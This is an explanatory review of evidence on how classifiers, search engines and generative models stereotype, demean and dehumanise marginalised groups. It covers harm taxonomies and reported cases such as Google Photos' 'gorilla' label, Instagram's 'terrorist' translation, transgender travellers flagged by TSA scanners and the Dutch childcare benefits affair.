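# Stereotyping, humiliation and dehumanisation by algorithms: the evidence on automated categorisation of marginalised groups

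## How algorithms sort people, and what stereotyping, humiliation and dehumanisation mean

In automated social categorisation, a computer system assigns people to social groups, or traits to those groups. Photo software does this when it tags a face as a woman's, and a chatbot does it when it invents a life story to suit a surname. It can affect anyone who appears in a photograph or a database, but research concentrates on marginalised groups, which *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) defines as communities that face structural forms of social exclusion. The groups studied are usually defined by race, gender identity, disability, caste, religion or migration.

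Christopher reports in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* that Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to tidy the English in his application for postdoctoral fellowships in sociology. ChatGPT also changed his surname to Sharma, a name that Indians associate with privileged high castes. "Singha" signals a Dalit, a member of the castes that others long treated as untouchable. The application had not mentioned his surname, and ChatGPT apparently expanded an "s" in his email address.

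The system supplied a name that also implied a caste, based on one letter. It is harder to say who was affected. Singha was, but if the same substitution happens to other applicants, it also affects Dalits in general and everyone who reads the letters. The kind of harm is even harder to identify. A wrong name might lose an applicant a fellowship. Even if it doesn't, the edit put a high-caste name where an academic's name belongs. The same three questions come up for every output that researchers have studied in this field: what the system did, whom it affected and what kind of harm was involved. The answers depend first on how the system works.

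### Three ways a machine sorts people

A classifier assigns tags to things from a fixed list. Its developers write the list, which might have a few thousand tags for photographs, and gather images that people have already tagged from it. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its outputs match the human tags as often as possible. For a new photograph, the classifier computes a score for every tag and returns the tag with the highest score, so it can't return one that the developers left off the list.

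Social categories can enter an algorithm through its list of tags, as when a gender classifier has only two tags and so can assign only two genders. Social categories can also enter through associations that no developer wrote as rules. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happens in image tagging. When the tags name social groups, the system ties visible features to those groups and may tag a woman on a snowboard as a man. When the tags name something else, such as occupations, the system can tie features common in one group to an occupation. Long hair, which is more common among women, can then make the system more likely to tag a photograph of a doctor as "nurse".

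A search engine picks up categories of people from the pages it indexes and from its users' clicks, not from a predefined list. It finds pages that match the words of a query and ranks them by their wording, links from other sites, and what earlier users clicked on after similar queries. Shelby and colleagues cite the query "unprofessional hairstyles", which returned images of Black women disproportionately often. An engine can produce that result just because those words and pictures appear together on pages, whether the pages endorse the judgement or protest against it. Clicks can then reinforce the pattern, since results near the top attract more of them.

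Generative models produce new text or images. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Words and ideas that often occur together in the text tend to occur together in the output. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes a test in which Google's Gemini was asked about a successful Indian entrepreneur named Sunita Kamble. Gemini described a Dalit woman who had founded a sustainable packaging company and created leadership opportunities for marginalised women. When the surname was Sharma, it described a venture-backed founder in AI health technology with several "30 Under 30" listings. Both women succeed, but only Kamble's career is organised around her caste. The comparison shows that a surname is enough to produce this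 difference, though a single pair of outputs cannot show how often it happens.

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), models pick up implicit bias and slanted framing as well as openly abusive text, and are also affected by the scarcity of text from some cultures. Filters that developers use to select "high quality" text can worsen these problems because they favour what outsiders write about a group over what its members write. Later training can then narrow the range of answers until the model portrays a group in only one way.

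These systems now overlap more. Google places generated summaries, called AI Overviews, alongside its search results, and Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups of People*, reported overtly racist summaries on that subject. A user may therefore get a ranking and generated text from one query, and a category could have entered each by a different route.

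Deleting the sensitive field often fails to stop an algorithm from sorting people by it. The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* describes hiring software that reconstructs caste from address, school, father's occupation and gaps in employment after the employer has removed surnames. Data scientists call this redundant encoding, meaning that several seemingly neutral variables together carry the information that the missing one held. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, notes that accurate predictions will often require factors that correlate with a legally protected trait. There is no obvious level of correlation at which a factor becomes unacceptable, so someone has to decide where to set the limit. Categories can also enter well after data collection, which is why *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019)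 asks practitioners to check development, evaluation and deployment too.

### What changes when a machine does it

People sort each other all the time. Psychologists use "social categorisation" for the process by which people place themselves and others in differentiated groups, mostly automatically and above all by sex, race and age. Chaudhuri, Bobrow and Chatterjee (2026), in *Who Do We Remember?*, measured it with a memory test known as "Who Said What". Some 500 American adults saw eight faces that varied by sex, by race (Black or white) and by whether the person had a scar. Each face came with three short remarks, such as "I have a pet dog". After a distracting task, participants had to match the remarks to the faces, which nobody had told them to expect. Only the mistakes count. Confusing one man with another suggests that the participant had filed the speaker under "man", whereas confusing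 a man with a woman suggests nothing of the kind. For each cue the researchers computed

categorisation score = (errors within the category − errors across categories) ÷ all errors.

Random guessing would give a score slightly below zero, because three of the seven wrong faces share any given feature with the speaker and four do not. Participants grouped the faces most strongly by sex, weakly by race and hardly at all by scar. Those who sorted strongly by sex or race grouped even less by scar. People sort others quickly, but how much they rely on one feature depends on what other features they can see.

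Categorisation still has drawbacks, which Beukeboom (2025) describes in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*. The perceiver reduces a person with many possible group memberships to one dimension, and sees members of the group as more alike, and more different from everyone else, than they are. The perceiver also overlooks the person's own circumstances and relies instead on what they expect of the type.

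Automated categorisation can cause these same harms and add others. One person's snap judgement affects the people they meet, whereas a tagging system applies the same association to every photograph its users upload, as does every product built on it. Sim and Cheesman (2020), in *What's the harm in categorisation?*, argue that speed and scale also make the resulting inequalities harder to see. Sim studied software for reporting sexual misconduct, in which users must choose from a ready-made list of experiences that includes "sexual harassment" and "verbal abuse". Users who could fit their experience to the list gained credibility with the vendors, while other users' experiences were pushed aside. Cheesman studied humanitarian aid, which agencies distribute according to measures of refugees' vulnerability, such as bodily abilities, food consumption and credit scores. Refugees had little capacity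 to contest the categories or to define themselves.

These are reflections on fieldwork, without counts of how many people the categories failed. The point about answering back still holds up well without such counts, because people can object when a stranger misjudges them in conversation, but if a tagger mislabels them, they may never learn that the label exists.

The claim about fixed categories fits classifiers and databases better than chatbots. Engelmann and Susser (2026) observe in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that a single generative model may represent the same user as a patient, a tenant, a migrant or a believer as the conversation shifts. The problem with chatbots is closer to the opposite, because the model can use an unlimited number of categories and the user cannot tell which of them is shaping the answer.

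### Stereotyping, demeaning, dehumanising, humiliating

These four words overlap in ordinary speech, and much of the confusion in the field comes from treating them as one.

Stereotyping means treating a trait as typical of a group's members and as distinguishing them from others. A system that tags female doctors as nurses stereotypes women. The trait can also be true of the individual. Katzman and colleagues note that some taggers tag men by profession and women by appearance, and that even if every tag is correct, the pattern presents work as the important thing about men and looks as the important thing about women. In psychology a stereotype is a belief, and Beukeboom distinguishes it from prejudice, which is a negative feeling. Software has no beliefs or feelings, so when the word is applied to software it has to describe the output and the pattern across outputs.

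To demean a group or a person is to portray them as lower in status or less deserving of respect. For example, an image tagger that labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" demeans the group by presenting a sacred occasion as dressing up. The label is not obviously a stereotype, because it attributes no trait to anyone.

Dehumanisation goes further and denies people humanness or human qualities. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) describes the two forms that the psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished. The animalistic form likens people to animals or denies them what separates humans from animals, such as rationality, refinement and moral sense. In the best-known automated case, Google Photos tagged Black people as gorillas. The mechanistic form likens people to objects or machines and denies them warmth, emotion, agency and depth. An aid system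 that treated a refugee only as a set of vulnerability scores would come close to this.

Vaes and colleagues add that dehumanisation comes in degrees and differs from dislike, since research on sexualised images of women has found that people can dehumanise those they like. They also describe a paradox in which a perceiver must recognise someone's humanity before denying it. A classifier can return "gorilla" without first recognising a person, so the psychology of dehumanisation applies far better to the people who read the label, and to the history that makes it an insult, than to the machine.

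Researchers disagree about how much dehumanisation explains even in how humans treat one another. Vaes and colleagues cite studies in which it helps to explain violence and the refusal of help beyond what negative judgement alone explains. Another study reports a conflicting result in its title, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*. If that finding generalises, a system that portrays a group as dishonest could do as much damage as one that portrays it as less than human.

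The philosopher Avishai Margalit defines humiliation as treatment that gives people a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured, whether or not they feel humiliated. Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, reports that Margalit applies this to poverty by asking whether the poor have good grounds for feeling humiliated, since they may have such grounds without feeling humiliated, or feel humiliated without them. The definition does not depend on intentions either, because Margalit is concerned with institutions, whatever the private motives of the clerks, police officers and teachers who act for them. This makes it easier to apply to software, which has no motives.

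Lukes finds the definition too loose. He argues that people easily agree on flagrant cases, but that it is hard to decide what counts as a sound reason when they interpret the same treatment differently. IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased'* (2026), for example, reports a student's complaint that AI edits to a university dining advertisement had changed his race and gender. Whether this was humiliation on Margalit's test depends on what the substitution meant, which neither the student's feeling nor an innocent purpose on the university's part would settle. Lukes reports that Margalit would presume in favour of the interpretation that vulnerable minorities themselves give. That is a sensible starting point, but Margalit leaves it unclear what would rebut the presumption.

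Lukes offers a narrower idea, ascriptive humiliation, which means mistreating people, in a setting of unequal power, on the basis of a status that others have assigned to them rather than anything they have done. The idea fits automated categorisation closely because these systems assign statuses to people. A label alone does not meet the definition, which also requires domination and mistreatment.

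### Representational and allocative harm

Researchers usually sort the resulting harms by what the affected people lose. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities. Shelby and colleagues divide it into lost opportunity, such as when a recruitment tool ranks men's applications above women's, and economic loss, such as when a pricing algorithm charges some groups more. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, regardless of what it gives or denies the group's members.

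The distinction comes from *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Crawford presented it to a much larger audience that year in a keynote at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference. According to Gizmodo's summary of the talk, engineers generally used "bias" to mean errors of estimation or samples that over- or under-represent a population. They had said less about how a system affects different groups of people, and the distinction provided terms for those effects.

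In practice the two kinds of harm overlap. The way people are portrayed can influence decisions about them, and a decision can itself convey a portrayal. Lukes made the second point about discrimination twenty years before Crawford's talk, noting that people refused a job because of their race lose the job and are also insulted by the reason. Singha's altered surname could have caused both kinds of harm, or only the representational kind.

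For years researchers focused mostly on allocation. Engelmann and Susser give two reasons. First, the systems that worried people most made predictions about loans, jobs and parole. Second, unequal distribution is easier to quantify than portrayal. Generative AI has changed the first, because its whole function is to express something, but portrayal is still harder to quantify. Engelmann and Susser find that researchers look for representational harm in three places: aggregate patterns (women tagged "beautiful", men tagged as engineers), single offensive outputs, and omissions. A test built for one can easily miss the others.

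Many researchers by default judge a portrayal by how accurately it represents the group. Engelmann and Susser reject accuracy as the final standard because groups have no settled boundaries against which to check a portrayal, members disagree about what misrepresents them, and an accurate portrayal can still help to keep a group subordinate.

### The taxonomies of Katzman and Shelby

Katzman and colleagues developed the most influential breakdown of representational harm for image tagging, the task of labelling what is salient in a picture. They chose image tagging partly because people read the tags, for instance as image descriptions for blind users. In their account, an output is harmful because it helps reproduce a hierarchy of social groups. They name four harms to groups, and treat the denial of self-identification separately as a harm to individuals that can cause any of the four.

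| Harm | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Repeats an over-general belief about a group | Tags female doctors as nurses |
| Demeaning | Suggests that a group deserves less respect | Tags a group's wedding clothing "costume" |
| Erasing | Fails to recognise a group, or things bound up with its identity | Omits the tag "person" for people in hijabs |
| Reifying | Presents a social group as natural and fixed | Reads one of two genders off a face |
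| Denying self-identification | Imposes a group label without the person's involvement or consent | Tags a non-binary person as a man |

Erasure can look harmless because nothing offensive appears. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes a case outside image tagging. Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, found that AI editing had removed the signs of it from a workplace photograph. BBC Wales tested AI tools and found several that removed visible differences from pictures.

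Remedies for one of these harms can cause another. Developers who worry about reifying gender can delete all gender tags, but then the system tags a march of women suffragists as "people", "walking" and "street", which omits what the march was about. Adding more group tags fixes this erasure, but the system then sorts people by appearance again. Katzman and colleagues think the choice should depend on how the system is used. A social media company might reasonably drop risky tags, while the makers of a tool for blind users might judge an occasional wrong tag better than no tag.

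They also warn against inferring the type of harm from the method used to measure it. Researchers can look for tags they already consider offensive, compare how often groups receive a tag, compare accuracy between groups, change one feature of an image and see whether the tags change, or inspect the model's internals. Any of these five methods can be used to study any of the four group harms. Researchers who find a gap in accuracy therefore still need to argue how it affects people.

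Shelby and colleagues extended the scheme from image tagging to algorithmic systems in general. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, found 14 descriptions of representational harm, and concluded that the Katzman categories could cover them all. The categories used for photo tags were thus also applied to search advertising, language models and toxicity filters, which tend to flag mentions of disability or of gay and transgender identities as toxic. Representational harm became one of five broad types, alongside allocative harm, quality-of-service harm (the system works worse for some groups), interpersonal harm and harm to society at large.

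Shelby and colleagues changed some details in their extension. They count the denial of self-identification as a representational harm and list a sixth type, alienating, for systems that fail to acknowledge why group membership matters to a scene. They credit this type to Katzman and colleagues and found it nowhere else in their corpus, but in the 2023 Katzman paper the same failure comes under erasing, with the suffragists as the example. They acknowledge that their review covers mainly academic work with a largely Eurocentric outlook. They finished gathering that work in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

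Later authors have kept adding to the scheme. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) applies it to voice systems and includes homogenisation, the merging of distinct subgroups into one, and normative bias, the treatment of some accents or ways of speaking as the standard from which others deviate. Erasure remains the least settled of the terms, so two research teams can both report measuring it when they have measured different things. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that one recent taxonomy, which defines harms as kinds of speech act, defines the act of erasing but not erasure itself.

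## Case reports: people insulted, searched or accused because of an automated label

Much of what the public knows about automated categorisation comes from individual incidents that someone reported. The best known involve photo software and social media, where the label itself was the harm. In airport security and the Dutch benefits system, officials acted on automated flags, and people had to undress in a side room or repay years of childcare benefits.

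### Black people labelled as animals

WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) reports that on 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, found that Google Photos had labelled a series of photos of him and a friend at a concert "gorilla". Google had just begun sorting users' pictures by what they showed, and the software had correctly recognised his brother's graduation. Alciné told the radio station that people had historically used the word for Black people, and he traced the comparison with apes back to slavery and the sale of people like cattle. He was struck that "of all derogatory terms to use, that one came up".

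The same app had tagged dogs as horses in May, according to BBC News' *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. The two mistakes are technically alike, but only the label applied to Alciné repeated an insult with a long history. He therefore had sound reason to feel humiliated, on Margalit's definition, although nobody at Google had intended the insult.

Alciné complained to Google on Twitter. Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, replied that this was "100% not OK", and WNYC reports that the company resolved the problem within 14 hours. A spokeswoman told BBC News that Google was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Zunger promised longer-term work on words that need care in photos of people and on the recognition of dark-skinned faces. Alciné still wanted to know what images Google had trained the software on. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*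 (2023), Google explained that the training data had included too few photos of Black people.

Google's immediate fix was to stop using the label "gorilla". New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) called this a "shoddy work-around", because Google had blocked the tag for actual gorillas too. Google had also removed "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). In May 2023 The New York Times tested Google's photo app on 44 images of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel reports that searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, although some of the pictures showed primates. Apple's photo app also failed to find the primates, though it returned a result for "gorilla" when the word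 appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment, and a Google spokesman said the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

That appears to be the latest published check, and Google has changed the search function since. Aspinall (2024), in *Improved search in Google Photos*, announced searches in everyday language and early access to a version that runs on Google's Gemini models. Google Photos evidently still blocks some search terms. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got no results for "weed" or "cannabis" but found the same pictures under "hemp". Nobody seems to have repeated the gorilla search on the new system, so it is unclear whether that block is still in place.

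Google's reasoning for the block is defensible. A few people can't search their zoo photographs for gorillas, but nobody finds a friend labelled "gorilla". However, the block hides whether the recognition ever improved, since the search returns nothing whether the classifier is good or bad. It also works only for words that someone at the company has thought of.

In 2021, Facebook users who watched a video of Black men saw an automated recommendation prompt asking whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The Daily Mail had uploaded the video more than a year earlier, in June 2020. It showed a white man apparently calling the police on a group of Black men who were celebrating a birthday, then cut to unrelated footage of officers arresting a Black tenant at his own home. One viewer told Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, who posted a screenshot on Twitter and asked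 friends at the company to escalate it. The New York Times reported the story the next day.

Facebook told BBC News that the prompt was "clearly an unacceptable error" and did not reflect the content of the video (*Facebook apology as AI labels black men 'primates'*). It apologised, began an investigation and disabled the entire topic-recommendation feature, a much broader response than blocking a few words. Nobody outside the company knows how many viewers had seen the prompt by then, or how long it had been appearing.

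Facebook showed the prompt to viewers, so the men in the video may never have seen it, and neither BBC News nor NPR quotes them. The case is good evidence that the system demeaned Black people in front of an audience, but it provides no evidence of how the men reacted. In Alciné's case, that evidence comes from his own account.

Blocking primate labels does not stop software from labelling people as other animals. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching his iPhone for pictures of his wife's late dog. The results for "dog" included a portrait of his late grandmother Anna, who was born in Ghana before independence and lived past 100. He had edited the portrait in black and white to bring out her dark skin against a white shirt and the long life that showed in her face and hand. He suspects that this editing, which he had meant as a tribute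 to her humanity, misled the software.

Damien calls the mistake "dreadful" but notes that it affected one image in a library that contains Anna several times. He objects as much to the app's lack of a way to report a false match, which meant he could either delete the portrait or see it again every time he looked for the dog. He asked Apple for a software update that would let users correct such results and submit them as training material. The case rests on his own account and screenshots, and PetaPixel prints no reply from Apple.

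### "Terrorist" in a translated profile

In October 2023, soon after Hamas's attack on Israel, Instagram users noticed a fault in the button that translates profiles. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that Instagram, which belongs to Meta, had mistranslated the profile of a TikTok user called ytkingkhan. The profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". Instagram translated this as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom."

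The user then deleted the word and the flag, and the Arabic phrase came out as "Thank God". The Arabic was identical both times, so the reference to Palestinians must have triggered the insertion. He removed the word and the flag together, so it is unclear whether either alone would have been enough. He was not Palestinian himself. He set up the profile to test the problem after a friend, who did not want to be named, spotted it and told him.

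Meta apologised at once, saying it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations in some of our products". Six days later it had still not explained the cause, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. People speculated about a disgruntled employee or state interference. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought a learned association was more likely. Older translation software worked word by word, whereas current models relate all the words in a long stretch of text to one another. If "Palestinian" and "terrorist" often occur together in the training text, Arabic script beside "Palestinian" may be enough for the model to produce "terrorist". Nicholas reasoned that the model must have learned the association elsewhere, since nothing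 in the profile suggested it.

Their explanation fits ytkingkhan's results, but they stressed that they could not confirm it because Meta would not disclose which model it used. The cause matters because bias in the English training data, bias in the Arabic data and a shortage of text in particular Arabic dialects would each need a different fix.

US Senator Elizabeth Warren then sought the information in a December 2023 letter, citing the translations and reports that Meta had hidden comments. Meta normally hid a comment when its software was at least 80% certain that the comment was hateful. The Wall Street Journal had reported that, after the attack, Meta halved that threshold across much of the Middle East and then lowered it to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. If the software's percentages are accurate, three out of four comments right at the 25% threshold broke no rule.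 Meta described the translation as a mistake, but it chose to set the 25% threshold for Palestinian territories users alone.

According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2024), Meta's January 2024 reply provided none of the information needed to compare its treatment of Arabic or Palestine-related content with that of other content. More than 90 civil society organisations had raised the same concerns. Journalists had obtained an apology from Meta within hours, but the company did not give them or the senator an explanation.

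### Transgender travellers at airport scanners

Before a passenger enters a body scanner at an American airport, an officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) presses a pink button for a woman or a blue one for a man, usually after a glance lasting a few seconds. According to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, the software then compares the scan with the body type expected for the selected sex. If the officer presses pink and the scanner detects something at the groin, it can flag a body part as a possible weapon by highlighting the area on an outline of a human figure. The officers can't tell from the screen whether it is a body part or a weapon, so they search the passenger.

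A trial lawyer whom ProPublica calls Olivia, a transgender woman, set off this alarm at Fort Lauderdale in September 2017. An officer patted her down, then did so again in a private room. Olivia told her which body part the officer was feeling. Three more officers came in, and a supervisor said that a man would have to search Olivia, although the TSA's rule is to match the officer's gender to the gender the passenger presents as. When Olivia refused, they told her she could not fly. She began to cry, asked whether she could just show them, and pulled down her skirt and underwear. They then let her go to her gate. She spent the weekend of a family wedding replaying the scene.

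Terra Fox, another transgender woman, told ProPublica that two male officers in Albuquerque instructed her to pull down her leggings and show them her genitals, and that the search made her miss her flight. "Every time I travel, I have to cry and feel humiliated," said Fox, who has to travel often for work. In St. Louis in 2014, Allister McGuire, a transgender man, set off the alarm for his chest. He said that two male officers made him take off his chest binder and then lifted each of his breasts with their hands. He did not fly again for five years. CNN quotes a traveller named Alexander who avoided flying for about three years after a traumatic experience.

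The scanner displayed only a yellow box, with no slur or even the word "transgender". The humiliation these people describe came from what officers did next, in an unequal setting where the passenger could either submit or miss the flight. These cases fit Lukes's narrower idea of ascriptive humiliation better than the photo cases do, because the mistreatment followed from a status that someone else had assigned by pressing a button.

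Officers who followed the TSA's stated rules would not have let Olivia undress or sent male officers to search Fox. Training might have prevented the worst of what happened, but the alarm would still have gone off, because the scanner had only two settings and neither fitted them. Several women who were not transgender also told ProPublica that their breasts had triggered the alarm after officers scanned them as men, which they believed was because of their short hair or baggy clothes. One officer said that when she was unsure, "I flip a coin in my head and hit a button". She then asked the passenger whether she had scanned them right and, if not, scanned them again with the other button.

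Six weeks after Olivia complained, the TSA told her by letter that its officers had followed standard procedure. It did not address her statement that she had exposed herself, and it refused her request for the evidence behind the finding. ProPublica checked her story against her original complaint, her photographs of the officers and an audio recording from the end of the incident. The TSA has no cameras in private screening rooms. It did not answer detailed questions about Fox's and McGuire's accounts, but its press secretary said that officers screen everyone without regard to gender identity and do not conduct strip searches, though passengers may have to "adjust clothing".

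Three advocacy groups had warned the agency about the problem in December 2010, soon after the scanners arrived, citing reports that officers had questioned two transgender men. A change to the machines took more than a decade. TSA's *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* describes less invasive procedures from May 2022 for alarms in sensitive areas, and a new gender-neutral algorithm that the agency planned to install nationwide by the end of June 2023. The TSA expected the new software to halve false alarms for all travellers, which would mean that the two buttons had made the scanners less accurate.

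### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The most damaging case was in the Netherlands. Parents there receive childcare benefit as an advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and the tax administration settles the exact amount afterwards. Its benefits office used a risk model that scored applications for the likelihood of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. These officials could see that an application's score was high, but not why.

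Once the office suspected a family, it often stopped the benefit and demanded back everything the family had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. A missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution could be enough for this. Officials could also record that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, and that parent could then not get the ordinary repayment plan. Parents lost homes, jobs and marriages because of the debt, and many did not know what they had done wrong.

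The affair came to light slowly. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, took up the cases of parents who had used the same childminding agency and whose benefits had all stopped. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of more than 200 such families, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws pursued the story from 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, after questioning ministers and officials under oath. The government promised affected parents €30,000 each and resigned in January 2021. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had already found that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

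This case is better documented than the others because a regulator and a parliament could demand files and testimony, which Warren could not do with a letter to Meta. The evidence also makes it harder to blame an algorithm. Fraud teams picked out whole groups of parents without using the model, and the rule of reclaiming everything came from officials' and judges' strict reading of the law. Nationality was clearly an input, and the office clearly treated tens of thousands of parents unjustly, but it is much less clear how many of them came under suspicion because of that one indicator.

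The harm was first allocative, as defined in the previous section, because families lost money they were entitled to. But the state had also accused them of cheating, sometimes telling their employers and relatives too, and repaying the money does not by itself withdraw that accusation.

### Which cases become known

The people who publicised these cases were well placed to do so. Alciné built software and knew whom to contact at Google. Groves had worked at Facebook. Damien is a photographer and technologist who could write for a photography site, and Olivia is a lawyer who photographed the officers and kept a recording. The Palestinian friend who first saw the translation stayed anonymous, and someone else made the video. A refugee without these advantages is no less likely to have a phone mislabel a family picture, but is less well placed to publicise the error.

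Cases also spread more widely when a screenshot can show what happened. The word "gorilla" under a photograph needs no explanation. A screenshot can't show that a system ranks one group's applications slightly lower, and it can't show most erasures. The Dutch parents each saw only their own letter, and it took a lawyer with several clients to notice the pattern. Some errors stay hidden even from the person concerned. Damien found his grandmother among the pictures of dogs only because he searched for dogs.

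Earlier stories influence later ones too. The reports on Facebook's prompt and on Damien's search both mention the gorilla label of 2015, which gave journalists a ready comparison for any system that confuses Black people with animals. WNYC mentioned in the same year that Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had tagged people as "animals" and concentration camps as "jungle gyms", but those cases are far less famous. Repetition can also spread small mistakes. BBC News wrote of "a black couple", and PetaPixel still called them a couple ten years later, although Alciné had described the other person as a friend.

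Catalogues of incidents share the limits of the press coverage they draw on. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, uses press articles as its reports, including one from New York Magazine on the Google Photos case. A rise in its entries could mean that systems are failing more often, that more people are using them, or that editors have become more interested.

Official complaint records, like press reports, are incomplete. ProPublica found that 298 civil rights complaints to the TSA between January 2016 and April 2019, or 5% of the total, concerned the screening of transgender people, who make up slightly less than 1% of the population. The true share may be higher, because the agency had filed Olivia's complaint under a category for sex and gender that explicitly excluded transgender cases. That category held another 15% of complaints, or roughly 900. Most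 incidents also go unreported. Of the 174 transgender and gender-nonconforming people who answered ProPublica's call for experiences, only 14 said they had complained. Others did not know how, feared outing themselves or did not want to relive the experience.

Unlike Olivia's and Fox's individual accounts, a survey can show how often people have trouble at airport checkpoints, because it also counts those who had none. *Travel & Airport Security*, by the transgender rights organisation A4TE, cites the 2015 U.S. Transgender Survey, in which 43% of respondents who had passed through airport security in the previous year reported at least one problem related to their gender identity or expression. The respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, and the figure covers rude remarks as well as scanner alarms. Even so, it suggests that trouble like Olivia's and Fox's is not rare.

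A single case can mislead about whether software treats one group worse than another. Roy A., a lawyer in Berlin who campaigns against discrimination, found that his iPhone had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril investigated for the research group AlgorithmWatch in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, and a white colleague reported that the iPhone had given her children the same label. On those two reports alone, the software might have been bad at recognising people of any skin colour. Kayser-Bril altered one of the pictures, which showed cartoon characters, so that only the skin tone differed. Apple's software labelled both versions "People" but only the darker one "Animal", and Google's image-labelling service added "Mammal" only to the darker one. With other cartoon characters, a dark overlay on the skin made Google's service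 choose an animal label in most cases. He gives no count, and he tested cartoons rather than photographs, but the comparison revealed a difference by skin tone that the two reports could not.

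## Tests of search engines, from autocomplete to AI summaries

Kayser-Bril changed one thing in a picture and kept the rest. Search engines suit this kind of test even better, because anyone can type a query, swap the word that names a group and compare the results. In a systematic version, called an audit, researchers feed a system controlled inputs and compare its outputs across social groups, without needing the company's code or cooperation. But each finding applies only to the date, place and exact wording of the search, and companies change their engines constantly, so someone who repeats a famous search today will often see nothing wrong.

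### Results, adverts and autocomplete, 2011 to 2013

In 2011 Safiya Noble, a doctoral student in library and information science, searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography on the first page of results. She finished a thesis on the subject in 2012 and later wrote *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). The book covers searches about several groups, and its main comparison is between "black girls" and "white girls".

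Noble argues that such results stem from how Google's search business works, not from glitches. Google sells advertising, and a page's rank depends partly on how much money and skill its owner puts into ranking for a phrase. Pornographers had put more into "black girls" than anyone writing for Black girls had, so a girl who looked up her own group found it presented as a sexual product. Noble also rejects Google's position that responsibility lies with the people who make the pages and type the queries. She notes that the company declined to curate lawful results by hand but let advertisers pay for places above them.

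Noble ran the searches herself and interpreted the results closely. Her searches establish that the results appeared, with "white girls" as a baseline, but not how many other people saw the same page, or how much of the blame belongs to advertising and how much to the pages that existed. The book's most serious claim, which concerns Dylann Roof, goes furthest beyond what the searches can show. Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that looking up "black on white crime" had started his radicalisation. Noble ran a similar search and found white supremacist sources, which makes his account of what he read more credible but cannot show what he would have done had he not read it.

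Google had changed the results for "black girls" by the time the book came out. In February 2018 an official account of the IEEE, an association of engineers, criticised the book because a search suggested in its blurb no longer gave the predicted results. The association's outreach historian later admitted that he had not read the book, and apologised. The 2018 results reflected Google's change and don't refute a screenshot from 2011. Google had not fixed all of its products, however. In 2020 Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin reported in The Markup, an investigative news site, that Google's tool for choosing advertising keywords still offered mostly pornographic phrases for "Black girls", "Latina girls" and "Asian girls", and no phrases at all for "White girls". Google blocked the suggestions after they asked about them, much as it had blocked "gorilla".

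Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, ran a larger test in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). A search for her name had produced an advert suggesting that she had an arrest record, which she did not. She chose first names that American parents had given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies, and found more than 2,000 full names of real people with those first names. She searched for each full name on Google and on the news site Reuters, which carried Google's adverts, and recorded whether the advert for a public-records company contained the word "arrest".

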